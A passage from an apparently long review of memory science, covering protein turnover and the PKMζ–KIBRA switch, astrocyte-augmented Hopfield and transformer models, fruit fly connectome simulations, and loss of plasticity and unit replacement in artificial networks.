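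If a protein has a half-life of h days, the fraction of the original molecules left after t days is (1/2)^(t/h). A year contains 73 half-lives of five days, so the fraction left is (1/2)^73, or about one in 10^22. A synapse contains far fewer than 10^22 molecules. If it started with a million copies of the protein, about one would be left after 100 days.

| Half-life | Original molecules left after 30 days | Original molecules left after a year |
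|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 10^55 |
| 5 days | 1 in 64 | 1 in 10^22 |
| 30 days | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,600 |

The uncertainty about lifetimes therefore makes little difference to Crick's problem. DNA lasts, but *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* notes that there is no evidence that learning stores memories in its sequence. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* argues that memories survive turnover because each is spread across many synapses. That would protect a memory against the loss of a few synapses, but proteins decay at every synapse, so the brain still needs some way to restore what it loses.

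### A switch that renews itself

Crick suggested that the molecules at a synapse might be replaced one at a time, with the remaining ones passing on their state. For example, a protein might consist of two identical units, each of which can carry a chemical tag. An enzyme tags one unit only if the other is already tagged. Learning tags both units. When one later decays, an untagged unit replaces it, and the enzyme tags the new unit because the other still has its tag. A pair with no tags stays untagged. The pair is therefore a switch with two stable states, either of which can outlast the individual molecules.

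The switch fails if the second copy decays before the enzyme has tagged the first copy's replacement. If each copy decays at a rate k and tagging takes a time τ, the switch fails at a rate of about 2k²τ. With a five-day half-life, k is 0.139 per day. The pair would hold its state for about 1.7 years on average if tagging took an hour, and for about 100 years if it took a minute.

This calculation assumes that nothing else removes the tags, but real cells contain enzymes that do. *A New Principle for Information Storage in an Enzymatic Pathway Model* describes a more detailed simulation of Crick's mechanism. The simulated memory lasted about an hour when the molecules lasted about a minute, and more than six months when they lasted an hour. When the molecules lasted longer than a day, turnover hardly affected the memory. Most synaptic proteins last longer than that, so the mechanism is feasible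 in principle.

One candidate for such a switch is CaMKII, an enzyme that can activate other copies of itself. *Synaptic memory survives molecular turnover* (Lee, Chen and Nicoll, 2022) found that slices of hippocampus kept in culture for two weeks had lost all their original CaMKII, but their synapses still had a trace of CaMKII activity from before the slices were prepared. However, most drugs that block CaMKII stop long-term potentiation from starting and do not reverse it later. Another enzyme, PKMζ (PKMzeta), has therefore become the main alternative.

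### PKMζ and KIBRA

PKMζ strengthens synapses by increasing the number of glutamate receptors on the receiving neuron. Its close relatives contain a section that keeps them inactive until a signal arrives. PKMζ lacks this section, so it is always active, and its effect depends on how much of it there is. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, proposed that it forms a switch with KIBRA, a protein that holds other molecules in place at the synapse:

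1. Strong stimulation causes the neuron to make more PKMζ in its dendrites.
2. KIBRA at the stimulated synapses binds the PKMζ, which keeps it there and slows its breakdown.
3. The bound PKMζ maintains the extra receptors.
4. As molecules of either protein decay, new ones take their places in the complex.

The last step probably requires more than one molecule of each protein. In *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026) explain that a single PKMζ-KIBRA pair eventually separates, and the free PKMζ then breaks down quickly. In a complex of three pairs, the remaining molecules can bind a replacement. The evidence for these larger complexes is still indirect, because it comes from a mathematical model and structures predicted by the AI program AlphaFold 3.

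Tsokas and colleagues tested the proposal with ζ-stat, a drug that stops the two proteins from binding. In slices of mouse hippocampus, they strengthened one set of synapses and added the drug three hours later. These synapses lost their extra strength over the next four hours, while synapses on an unstimulated pathway did not change. The strength did not return when they washed out the drug, although new stimulation could strengthen other synapses. The drug had apparently erased the change rather than masked it.

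The group then trained mice to avoid one sector of a slowly rotating platform, where they received shocks. A day later, 11 mice received ζ-stat in the hippocampus and 11 received an inactive solution. Two days after that, the treated mice no longer avoided the sector, but they could learn to avoid a new one. A second inhibitor, which imitates part of KIBRA, disrupted the memory even four weeks after training (nine treated mice, seven controls). By then, only about 2% of the original molecules would have remained, given a half-life of five days.

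However, ζ-stat in the hippocampus did not affect mice's memory of a box where they had received shocks, the type of memory that many of the experiments on glia tested. PKMζ and KIBRA therefore cannot be the only way mice maintain memories.

### Mice without PKMζ

The early evidence for PKMζ relied on ZIP, an inhibitor that erased established memories. Two groups then bred mice without the gene for PKMζ and found that the mice learned and remembered normally. ZIP still erased their memories, so it does not act only through PKMζ. It can also suppress neural activity in general. *aPKC in neuronal differentiation, maturation and function* reports that long-term potentiation was normal even when researchers deleted the gene in adult mice, which seemed to rule out compensation during development.

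Todd Sacktor's laboratory, which had proposed the role of PKMζ, replied that a related enzyme, PKCι, takes over when PKMζ is missing. *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory* reports that a drug selective for PKMζ disrupted memory only in normal mice, whereas one selective for PKCι disrupted it only in mice without PKMζ. ZIP blocks both enzymes, which would explain why it worked in both kinds of mice.

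The laboratory has since deleted both genes. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, found that potentiation in the hippocampus then faded within one or two hours. The eight mice without either enzyme learned to avoid the shocks during a session but did not remember this the next day, while eight that still had PKCι remembered. When the group deleted only PKMζ in adult mice, they found about four times the usual amount of PKCι a week after training, so compensation can evidently happen in adults.

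This answers the knockout results well, but it changes the claim. The mouse hippocampus appears to need at least one of the two enzymes for this kind of memory, not PKMζ in particular. The double deletion came before training, so it cannot distinguish a role in forming memories from a role in maintaining them. The evidence for maintenance comes from the inhibitors, and ζ-stat had no effect in mice without PKMζ, which makes a side effect unlikely. Sacktor's laboratory and its collaborators did all of this work, so it needs independent replication.

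Memory may not need a dedicated switch. *In memoriam*, a set of commentaries on CaMKII, discusses Richard Morris's suggestion that a molecule might trigger a structural change at the synapse and then play no further part. Routine repair would preserve the larger synapse, as builders can replace a house's bricks without changing its plan. If so, blocking PKMζ a month after training should not have impaired memory. The results with late injections therefore favour a continuing role for the enzyme, at least in the memories that depend on it.

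Even if the PKMζ account is right, the standard view of learning can still hold, because the switch preserves the strength of one synapse and the memory depends on the pattern of strengths across many.

### Timing in a single Purkinje cell

A stronger claim is that neurons store some memories internally, in a form other than synaptic strength. The best evidence comes from experiments on blinking. If a tone always precedes a puff of air to the eye by the same interval, an animal learns to blink just before the puff is due. The learned response depends on Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. These cells fire continuously and inhibit the neurons that trigger the blink, so the animal blinks when the Purkinje cells pause.

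*Flow of Time* describes the usual circuit explanation, in which the tone activates different members of a large population of granule cells at different moments. These cells send signals to the Purkinje cell, which could learn the interval through changes at the synapses that are active at the right time.

Johansson and colleagues tested this in 2014 by bypassing the granule cells' normal activity. As *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* explains, they replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the fibres that carry signals from the granule cells. They replaced the air puff with stimulation of the climbing fibre, which normally signals the puff to the Purkinje cell. The fibres no longer provided the usual range of delays, but the Purkinje cell still learned to pause at the right time. Its firing was lowest about 75 milliseconds before the second stimulus was due, and this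 timing shifted when the researchers changed the interval between the stimuli. Blocking nearby inhibitory neurons did not abolish the timed pause.

*Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* concludes from such results that the Purkinje cell itself stores the interval. But the memory could still be at the synapses. In later work, Johansson's group disrupted the timing by blocking mGluR7, a glutamate receptor. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) models how reactions started by this receptor could measure the interval separately at each synapse, so that each synapse would store a delay as well as a strength.

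Either explanation would require adding to the standard account, which usually treats a synapse as having only a strength. It is less clear how much animals rely on a Purkinje cell's ability to learn an interval on its own. The cell might be able to do this when an electrode drives its inputs, yet normally get most of its timing from the granule cells.

### Editing gene activity in engram cells

A neuron could also store information by changing which of its genes are active. Cells do this partly through epigenetic marks, which are chemical changes to DNA or the proteins that package it that leave the DNA sequence unchanged. In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025) altered these marks at a single gene, *Arc*, in engram cells of the mouse dentate gyrus. They used a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR that attaches to a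 chosen stretch of DNA without cutting it.

When the tool made *Arc* less active in cells that had taken part in fear training, mice froze less in the box two days later (nine edited mice, nine controls). In mice given weak training, making *Arc* more active increased freezing (11 edited mice, nine controls). It caused no extra fear in mice that had visited the box without receiving a shock. Switching on a protein that detaches the tool from the DNA reversed the increase.

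In two further experiments, Coda and colleagues started the editing four days after training, when the memory should already have stabilised. Activating *Arc* still strengthened the memory, and repressing the gene still weakened it. They acknowledge that they tested only one gene, in one brain region, with one task, and used only male mice.

These experiments are good evidence that gene regulation affects how strongly a mouse expresses a memory, but much weaker evidence that gene regulation stores the memory's content. The edit at *Arc* would have been the same whichever box the mouse had learned to fear, so the only information specific to the memory was which cells received the edit. *Arc* is also an important regulator of synaptic plasticity, and repressing it changed the activity of genes involved in inhibitory synapses. The edit may therefore have altered the memory by altering synapses.

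Storing memories in gene regulation would not avoid Crick's problem either. *'Memory and molecular turnover,' 30 years after inception* (Meagher, 2014) estimates that at some sites that control genes, marks on DNA have half-lives of hours and marks on the proteins that package it have half-lives of minutes. Cells would have to renew these marks even more often than they replace most synaptic proteins.

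### Spaced training without a nervous system

People and other animals remember more when training is spread over several sessions, an effect the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, looked for this effect in cells growing in a dish. They gave the cells a gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light, and put the gene under the control of CREB, a protein that switches on genes in neurons during memory formation. Many other kinds of cell also have CREB.

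The "training" consisted of three-minute pulses of drugs that activate some of the pathways serotonin activates in sea slug neurons. Four pulses ten minutes apart produced more luciferase a day later than one continuous 12-minute pulse. They also produced more than a single three-minute pulse, and the difference grew from about 1.4-fold after four hours to 2.8-fold after 24 because luciferase fell much further after the single pulse. Blocking CREB, or ERK, an enzyme that helps activate it, removed the advantage of spacing.

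Kukushkin and colleagues describe both of their cell lines as non-neural, but the first came from a neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve cells. The second line came from kidney cells, so it is a better test of whether non-neural cells show the effect. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells* reports that these cells also responded more strongly to spaced pulses than to one long pulse.

Synapses cannot explain the result in kidney cells, but they may still explain the spacing effect in animals, where the same chemistry could determine when a neuron makes lasting changes to its synapses. The kidney cell experiment shows that a cell can respond to the timing of a signal and retain the effect for a day, but not that it can store an association or use what it has retained to guide behaviour. If this counts as learning, then learning in the broadest sense does not need neurons, but the result reveals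 little about how a brain stores a specific memory, such as a face.

### Whether a durable memory would need rebuilding

Biological memory needs continual rebuilding because its material decays. The main working memory of most computers also needs rebuilding. It stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to read and rewrite it many times a second. A flash drive can hold the same data for years without power. An artificial network can keep its learned connection strengths in either, so memory needs rebuilding only in some storage materials. Some biological naturalists make the separate claim that self-maintenance matters for consciousness.

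Protein turnover might still help with learning. *Sequential replacement of PSD95 subunits in postsynaptic supercomplexes* proposes that synapses with slow protein replacement hold stable memories, while those with faster replacement allow new ones to form. The replacement rate would then help determine what an animal forgets, although an artificial system can forget by other means.

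## Models of neuron–astrocyte networks and simulations that leave glia out

If astrocytes do some of the computing in learning, we should be able to write down what they compute. Several groups have tried, mostly by adding astrocytes to simple mathematical models of memory. Others have simulated an entire fly brain without working glia and found that the simulation predicts some behaviour well.

### Memory in a Hopfield network

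The best-known model with astrocytes builds on a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Hopfield's network has N simple neurons, each either active (+1) or inactive (−1), and every pair is connected. A memory is a pattern of +1s and −1s across all the neurons. Given a damaged version of a stored pattern, the network should restore the original.

To store K patterns, the network sets the strength of the connection between neurons i and j to

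wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₘ ξᵢ(m) ξⱼ(m)

where ξᵢ(m) is the value of neuron i in pattern m and the sum runs over all K patterns. The connection is positive if the two neurons usually have the same value and negative if they usually differ, which is a version of Hebb's rule. During recall, the neurons take turns to add up their inputs. A neuron switches to +1 if its total is positive and to −1 if it is negative. These switches never raise a quantity called the energy:

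E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the current value of neuron i, and no neuron connects to itself. Because the energy cannot fall indefinitely, the network eventually settles. If it stores few enough patterns, it usually settles at or near the stored pattern that most resembles its starting state.

The limit arises because stored patterns interfere. When a network of N neurons storing K patterns is in one of them, that pattern contributes a signal of 1 to each neuron's input, while the others add random noise of about √(K/N). With 1,000 neurons and 140 random patterns, the noise is about 0.37, which flips around four neurons in the first round. These errors don't prevent recall, but above roughly 0.14 patterns per neuron the errors multiply and recall fails. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore hold about 140 patterns, and one of 10,000 neurons about 1,400.

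### Adding an astrocyte

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, extended this kind of network by placing a fine branch of a single astrocyte at every synapse. Their model keeps track of the voltage xᵢ of each neuron, the state sᵢⱼ of each synapse, and the calcium level pᵢⱼ in the astrocyte branch there. In the version they analysed mathematically, and leaving out constant inputs, these change as follows:

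- Neurons: τₙ dxᵢ/dt = −λxᵢ + Σⱼ g(sᵢⱼ) φ(xⱼ)
- Synapses: τₛ dsᵢⱼ/dt = −αsᵢⱼ + φ(xᵢ) φ(xⱼ) + ψ(pᵢⱼ)
- Astrocyte branches: τₚ dpᵢⱼ/dt = −γpᵢⱼ + Σₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗ ψ(pₖₗ) + g(sᵢⱼ)

The function φ turns a voltage into a firing rate, g turns a synapse's state into its strength, and ψ turns a calcium level into a signal. The terms with minus signs make each quantity decay, and the τs set how slowly it changes. The neuron equation describes an ordinary neural network. In the synapse equation, both the joint activity of the two neurons, as Hebb proposed, and calcium in the astrocyte change the synapse. That calcium depends on the calcium in other branches of the astrocyte, and Tᵢⱼₖₗ is the strength of the coupling between the branches at synapses ij and kl.

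To find where the network settles, Kozachkov and colleagues set the rates of change to zero and, for simplicity, ignored the decay of synapses and calcium. The synapse equation then gives ψ(pᵢⱼ) = −φ(xᵢ)φ(xⱼ). Substituting this into the branch equation gives g(sᵢⱼ) = Σₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗ φ(xₖ)φ(xₗ), so the strength of one synapse depends on the activity of neurons at all the others. With λ set to 1, the neuron equation becomes

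τₙ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼₖₗ Tᵢⱼₖₗ φ(xⱼ) φ(xₖ) φ(xₗ)

Hopfield's energy multiplies the values of two neurons at a time, because a synapse joins two neurons. The energy of this network multiplies four, as if one synapse could join four neurons that may be far apart. The model stores memories in the couplings between astrocyte branches by setting each coupling Tᵢⱼₖₗ to Σₘ ξᵢ(m)ξⱼ(m)ξₖ(m)ξₗ(m). The synaptic strengths follow from these couplings.

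Four-neuron interactions increase capacity because they give close matches much more weight. The overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern is the number of neurons that match minus the number that do not. If a network of 1,000 neurons is in one stored pattern, its overlap with that pattern is 1,000, while its overlap with an unrelated pattern is typically about 32 (the square root of 1,000), positive or negative. In a Hopfield network, each pattern pulls on the neurons in proportion to its overlap, so the correct pattern pulls about 32 times as hard as an unrelated one. In the astrocyte network, the pull is proportional to the cube of the overlap, so the correct pattern pulls about 32,000 times as hard.

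The pulls from unrelated patterns partly cancel, so their combined pull grows only with the square root of the number of patterns. Matching the correct pattern's pull takes about 32², or N, unrelated patterns in a Hopfield network and about 32,000², or N³, in the astrocyte network, where N is the number of neurons. Actual capacities are smaller by a constant factor but grow in the same way. With ten times as many neurons, a Hopfield network can store ten times as many patterns, and the astrocyte network can store a thousand times as many.

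### What the extra capacity costs

The model has N neurons, about N² synapses and about N² astrocyte branches. Kozachkov and colleagues count each of these as a unit, which gives roughly N memories per unit. They compare this with a design by Krotov and Hopfield that adds neurons instead of astrocytes. In that design, memories per unit stay constant as the network grows.

This count leaves out the couplings between branches. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million branches, and each must be coupled directly to all the others, which takes about a trillion couplings. Kozachkov and colleagues estimate that storing K patterns takes about KN adjustable numbers, one for each stored bit, so each branch needs about K/N couplings. If each branch had only ten, the network could store roughly 10N patterns, and its capacity would grow no faster than a Hopfield network's. They mention coupling between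 neighbouring branches as one way to fit the model to real astrocytes, but by their estimate, a network with a fixed number of neighbours per branch would lose the N³ capacity.

The same estimate implies that an adjustable parameter in the astrocyte stores about as much information as one in a synapse. The model's main proposal is that the brain may have a large additional set of these parameters outside its synapses.

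Neurons may also achieve high capacity without astrocytes. The preprint *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023) claimed that its model outperformed all known biological versions of this kind of memory. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network of neurons with standard synapses in which each hidden neuron takes part in many memories and capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. The network's connections could not store that many unrelated patterns, so the memories presumably have to share features, though many real memories do.

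### Which assumptions have support

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An astrocyte branch at every synapse | True of many synapses, including up to about 60% in the hippocampus |
| Astrocytes detect activity at synapses and change their strength | Observed, though researchers dispute how often transmitter release is responsible |
| Signals pass between branches of the same astrocyte | Some evidence |
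| Every branch directly influences every other | Not observed |
| Learning adjusts each coupling separately | Not observed |
| Couplings and synapses are equally strong in both directions | Plausible for couplings if calcium diffuses, unlikely for synapses |

The last assumption, symmetry, matters least, because Kozachkov and colleagues also trained a version without it to restore images with about 40% of their pixels masked. In the symmetric version, they stored 25 images and recovered four of them. These simulations confirm that the equations can work as a memory, but 25 images are too few to test how capacity grows.

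The assumption that learning adjusts each coupling is much more important, because without it the astrocyte could not store the memories. Yamamoto and Takano present the model alongside the finding that astrocytes tagged during learning become active again during recall, but this reactivation could also happen if every memory were stored in the synapses.

Kozachkov and colleagues propose a more direct test: stopping calcium from diffusing inside astrocytes to see whether recall suffers. Normal recall would be strong evidence against the model, unless another molecule carried the signal. A deficit would be harder to interpret, as in any blocking experiment.

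### A transformer with an astrocyte

Most current language models are transformers, a type of artificial network. A transformer's central operation, self-attention, compares each word in a text with the others and gives more weight to the most relevant ones. It then divides the weights by their total so that they add up to one. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, designed a circuit in which an astrocyte does this division.

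The circuit first takes in the words one at a time. Synapses between neurons store each word by a Hebbian rule, while the connections from neurons to the astrocyte keep a running sum of neuronal activity. When the circuit later processes a word, the astrocyte's calcium level is proportional to the total used in self-attention, and the astrocyte weakens the synapses by that factor. The group copied the learned weights of an existing language model into the circuit and fed it 200 words of text. With enough neurons, the astrocyte's signal closely followed the totals in the original model.

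The same paper includes a version without astrocytes, in which one inhibitory neuron does the division. The paper describes this version as less biologically plausible, because researchers dispute whether inhibition can divide a neuron's input in this way. But the astrocyte version has a comparable problem, since nobody has observed connections from neurons to astrocytes changing within a second. Whichever version is more plausible, the computation does not require an astrocyte, as ordinary transformers perform the division with a few lines of code.

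Other models make use of astrocytes' slow signalling. In *Formation of working memory in a spiking neuron network accompanied by astrocytes* (2020), a calcium signal in astrocytes keeps recently active synapses strong for a while, and its duration limits how many items the network can hold. With the chosen settings the limit was five or six, close to the three to five that most people can hold. This is weak evidence that human working memory depends on the same mechanism, because changing the duration of the signal changes the limit.

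### A fly brain from its wiring diagram

The most detailed tests of how much neurons can do alone use the fruit fly, whose entire brain researchers have mapped synapse by synapse. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In every simulated neuron, the voltage drifts back towards −52 millivolts, incoming impulses push it up or down, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches −45 millivolts. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses in the map and whether the sending neuron's predicted transmitter is excitatory or inhibitory. The group adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

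When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, the neuron fired in one run out of 100. The simulation also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding but not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments on live flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

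Of the 164 predictions that the group could check, 91% were consistent with experiments. This figure is somewhat inflated, because many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types, only 14 of which made flies extend the proboscis. A model that always predicted no effect would have been right for 87% of those cell types. The simulation did better, identifying ten of the 14 with one false positive. Excluding the screen, its accuracy was 84%.

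The simulated neurons are silent unless something excites them. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model does not reproduce behaviour that depends on one neuron releasing another from inhibition. It also failed to predict the role of a cell type that appears to act through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse. Shiu and colleagues add that the model has no direct electrical connections between neurons and no internal states, so a simulated fly would respond to sugar in the same way whether it was hungry or well fed. The model also cannot learn, because its connection strengths never change.

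The model has no glia either, yet it predicts these reflexes well, so glia probably do little moment-to-moment computing in them, at least once the circuit exists. The model does not simulate learning or changes of state, where the evidence for a role for astrocytes is strongest, so the result is much less informative about those.

### Later fly simulations

Much of the later work has tried to connect the simulated brain to a simulated body. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, detailed simulations of the fly's body could by then reproduce walking and flight, but fairly simple artificial networks controlled them. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead used the fly brain's wiring diagram as the structure of a controller that learned to move the body. Training makes it harder to judge how much the wiring itself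 contributes, because a flexible enough network can learn to walk with many different structures.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published brain code was based on the model of Shiu and colleagues, and that the company had not released the new part, which links the brain to the body. A new wiring diagram later prompted a wave of online demonstrations, including a fly brain that played a video game. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not complete the loop from sensation to movement.

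Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated the brain and nerve cord together, kept the settings of Shiu and colleagues, and did not train the network. Of the 172,433 units, 6,404 are cells labelled as non-neuronal. The simulation treats these cells as neurons, but they have only 0.07% of the output synapses. The simulated fly searched for 32 odour sources behind walls.

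| Version of the simulation | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with the same number of connections per neuron | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Leg commands replayed with the senses switched off | 2% |

The specific wiring matters. The result without the mushroom body is less surprising, because the group's rule for moving the legs uses the mushroom body's output to steer. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour, and only seven met the criteria they had set in advance. Two of these seven would turn the simulated body the opposite way from a real fly. One failure disappeared when the group added the electrical connection that real flies have between two of the neurons.

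The group also made the simulated fly learn by adding a rule that dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body. After training, the fly avoided a smell it had previously approached. With the wiring as mapped, however, any smell activated about 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5–10% in real flies. Training on one smell also changed the response to another just as much. Learning became reasonably specific only after the group reduced the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength.

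A network of neurons can therefore learn a simple association without glia if someone supplies the learning rule. The wiring diagram does not contain that rule and cannot show whether glia help carry it out in a real fly.

### How much glia could compute

*Glial Signaling* (2015, last updated 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that glia add at most a small factor to the brain's signalling capacity, mainly because their signals are slow. In one experiment on rat retinas, calcium waves travelled through glia at about 14 micrometres a second. At that speed a wave takes more than a minute to cross a millimetre, whereas an impulse in a fast axon takes about a ten-thousandth of a second.

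AI Impacts also argues that if glia did more computing than neurons, they should use a comparable amount of energy, but neuronal signalling appears to use most of the brain's supply. It calls this only mild evidence. The evidence is even weaker for memory, because glia could store a setting without using much energy.

How much information astrocytes carry depends on more than the speed of waves between cells, because separate branches could signal at the same time. If calcium rose throughout an astrocyte once every ten seconds, the cell would produce 0.1 signals a second. If it produced an independent signal once a second at each of 100,000 synapses, the total would be a million times higher. The true figure is probably well between these extremes, since branches often enclose several synapses together. But the uncertainty is too large for wave speed alone to show that glia contribute little.

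Glia could be important even if they carried information at a very low rate. If an astrocyte only determined, once every several minutes, whether a group of synapses should keep a recent change, it would carry almost no information compared with the neurons, but it could still determine which experiences an animal remembers.

### The detail that a brain emulation would need

Renaud Jolivet has argued for including glia in brain simulations. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his 2023 talk, he believes that understanding the brain requires a mechanistic account at the level of cells, and that other speakers had overlooked glia. He also acknowledged that researchers lack computational models of what glia do, and that such models are hard to build because glia have many functions and change their structure.

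Jolivet and AI Impacts disagree less than they seem to, because a process can use little computing power and still affect the result. Because glia are slow, simulating them should take less computing power. AI Impacts quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's point that a simulation could follow calcium in glia with coarser time steps than it needs for impulses. The main exception would be an astrocyte like the one in the memory model, which has a separate coupling between every pair of branches.

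How much detail an emulation needs depends on what it has to reproduce. Wiring and very simple neurons are enough for some of a fly's reflexes. To reproduce hunger, sleep or a month of learning, an emulation would also need rules for how neuromodulators, and probably glia, change the neurons over time. Simulating this detail in a large brain would take a lot of computing power. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which describes running the fly model on brain-inspired chips, warns that more realistic neurons or synapses could easily push a human-scale simulation beyond today's largest computers.

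The main obstacle may be missing measurements rather than computing power, though. Mineault notes that a wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between neurons but not their exact strengths or delays, or the electrical properties of each cell. To model glia, researchers would also have to measure how each kind of glial cell changes the synapses around it, which they have not done in most circuits.

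### Modelling a process and doing without it

If the memory model of Kozachkov and colleagues were correct, damaging the couplings in a mouse's astrocytes would destroy memories, and perhaps no other part of its brain could take over their role. But a computer running the model's equations would store the same patterns without astrocytes. Astrocytes would then be constitutive of memory in mice but not necessary for memory in general.

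A simulation that works without glia doesn't show that the animal could do without them. The fly simulations start from the wiring of an adult fly, whose glia had kept its neurons alive and may have helped shape its synapses. They don't have to grow or maintain that wiring, as a living fly does.

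## Pruning and replacement of units in artificial networks

Artificial networks learn without living cells. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to sort small photographs into 100 classes. It classified 76% of photographs it had not seen correctly, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. One such network is enough to refute the claim that every learning system needs glia, cell turnover or any other biological process.

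Machines may still have to do some of the jobs that these processes do in brains. Engineers have built rough counterparts of synaptic pruning and cell turnover, mostly for reasons that have little to do with biology.

### How gradient descent changes a network

Each unit in an artificial network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The most common function, ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights start as small random numbers. For each batch of training examples, the program measures the network's error, then uses backpropagation, working backwards through the layers, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, if raising a weight by 0.01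 would raise the error by 0.02, the slope is 2. With a step size of 0.01, the program lowers that weight by 0.02. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

### Removing and regrowing connections

The simplest form of artificial pruning removes the weights closest to zero. In 2015 Han and colleagues did this to AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and then trained the remaining weights further. They cut the network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. Without the extra training, accuracy began to fall when about a third of the connections were left, rather than about a tenth.

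AlexNet had already learned its task before Han's group pruned it, so pruning saved memory and computing time but played no part in the learning. Other methods prune during training. Mocanu and colleagues (2018) started with a sparse network, removed its weakest connections after each pass through the training data, and added the same number in random places. Evci and colleagues (2020) instead added connections where the gradient was steepest, so that changing the new weights would reduce the error fastest. With 80% of connections missing throughout training, their network classified about 74.6% of test images correctly, compared with 76.8% for the full network. Training the sparse network for five times as long almost eliminated the difference.

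*Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a more recent method that resets individual weights to help a network keep learning. The method scores every weight for usefulness and resets a fixed share of the lowest-scoring weights, each to either a new random value or the average starting value.

None of these programs needs anything like microglia, but each can read every weight in the network and delete any of them with no extra work. A brain has no central record of its synapses' strengths, so it needs some physical way to mark weak synapses and remove them, whether or not glia do this.

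### Why networks stop learning

Engineers usually train a network only once, whereas animals learn throughout their lives. Dohare and colleagues tested what happens when a network's training continues. They used 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which can be paired to make about half a million tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others, then moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder over time, so falling scores would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

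The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers to learn complex features, and some did worse. An earlier preprint, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, because the tests covered only the task the network had just practised.

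A network's performance can deteriorate during training even when its task does not change. Dohare and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated ant-like robot walk. Even with constant friction between its feet and the floor, the robot improved for about 3 million training steps and then got much worse. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt.

A network begins its first task with random weights but each later task with weights adapted to the previous one. Dohare and colleagues found that after many tasks the weights were larger than the initial random weights, many units had duplicated functions, and other units had died. A ReLU unit is dead if its total is negative for every input, so that it always outputs zero. A small change to its incoming weights leaves the output at zero, so the slope is zero and gradient descent never changes those weights. In one series of 800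 tasks, up to a quarter of the units died.

Later work has made the causes less clear. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, found that on the photograph task the networks with the most inactive units had the smallest weights. They also note that a unit can fail in the opposite way. If its total is positive for nearly every input, it passes the total on unchanged, and the network loses some of its ability to represent complex patterns. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, propose that at the start of a new task the error becomes almost flat in most directions, leaving gradient descent little slope to follow.

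### Continual backpropagation

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose is continual backpropagation, which combines gradient descent with the occasional replacement of a unit. In each layer, the program does the following:

1. It gives every unit a usefulness score, based on the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. The score is a running average: 0.99 times the old score plus 0.01 times the current value.
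2. It ignores units younger than a set age, such as 100 steps, and finds the lowest score among the rest.
3. When a replacement is due, it gives that unit new random incoming weights, drawn in the same way as at the start of training. It sets the outgoing weights, the score and the age to zero.

Suppose a unit's output is 0.5 and its outgoing weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The sizes of these weights add up to 0.6, so the current value is 0.3. If the unit then dies, its output is zero and its score falls by 1% each step, to about 37% of its former level after 100 steps.

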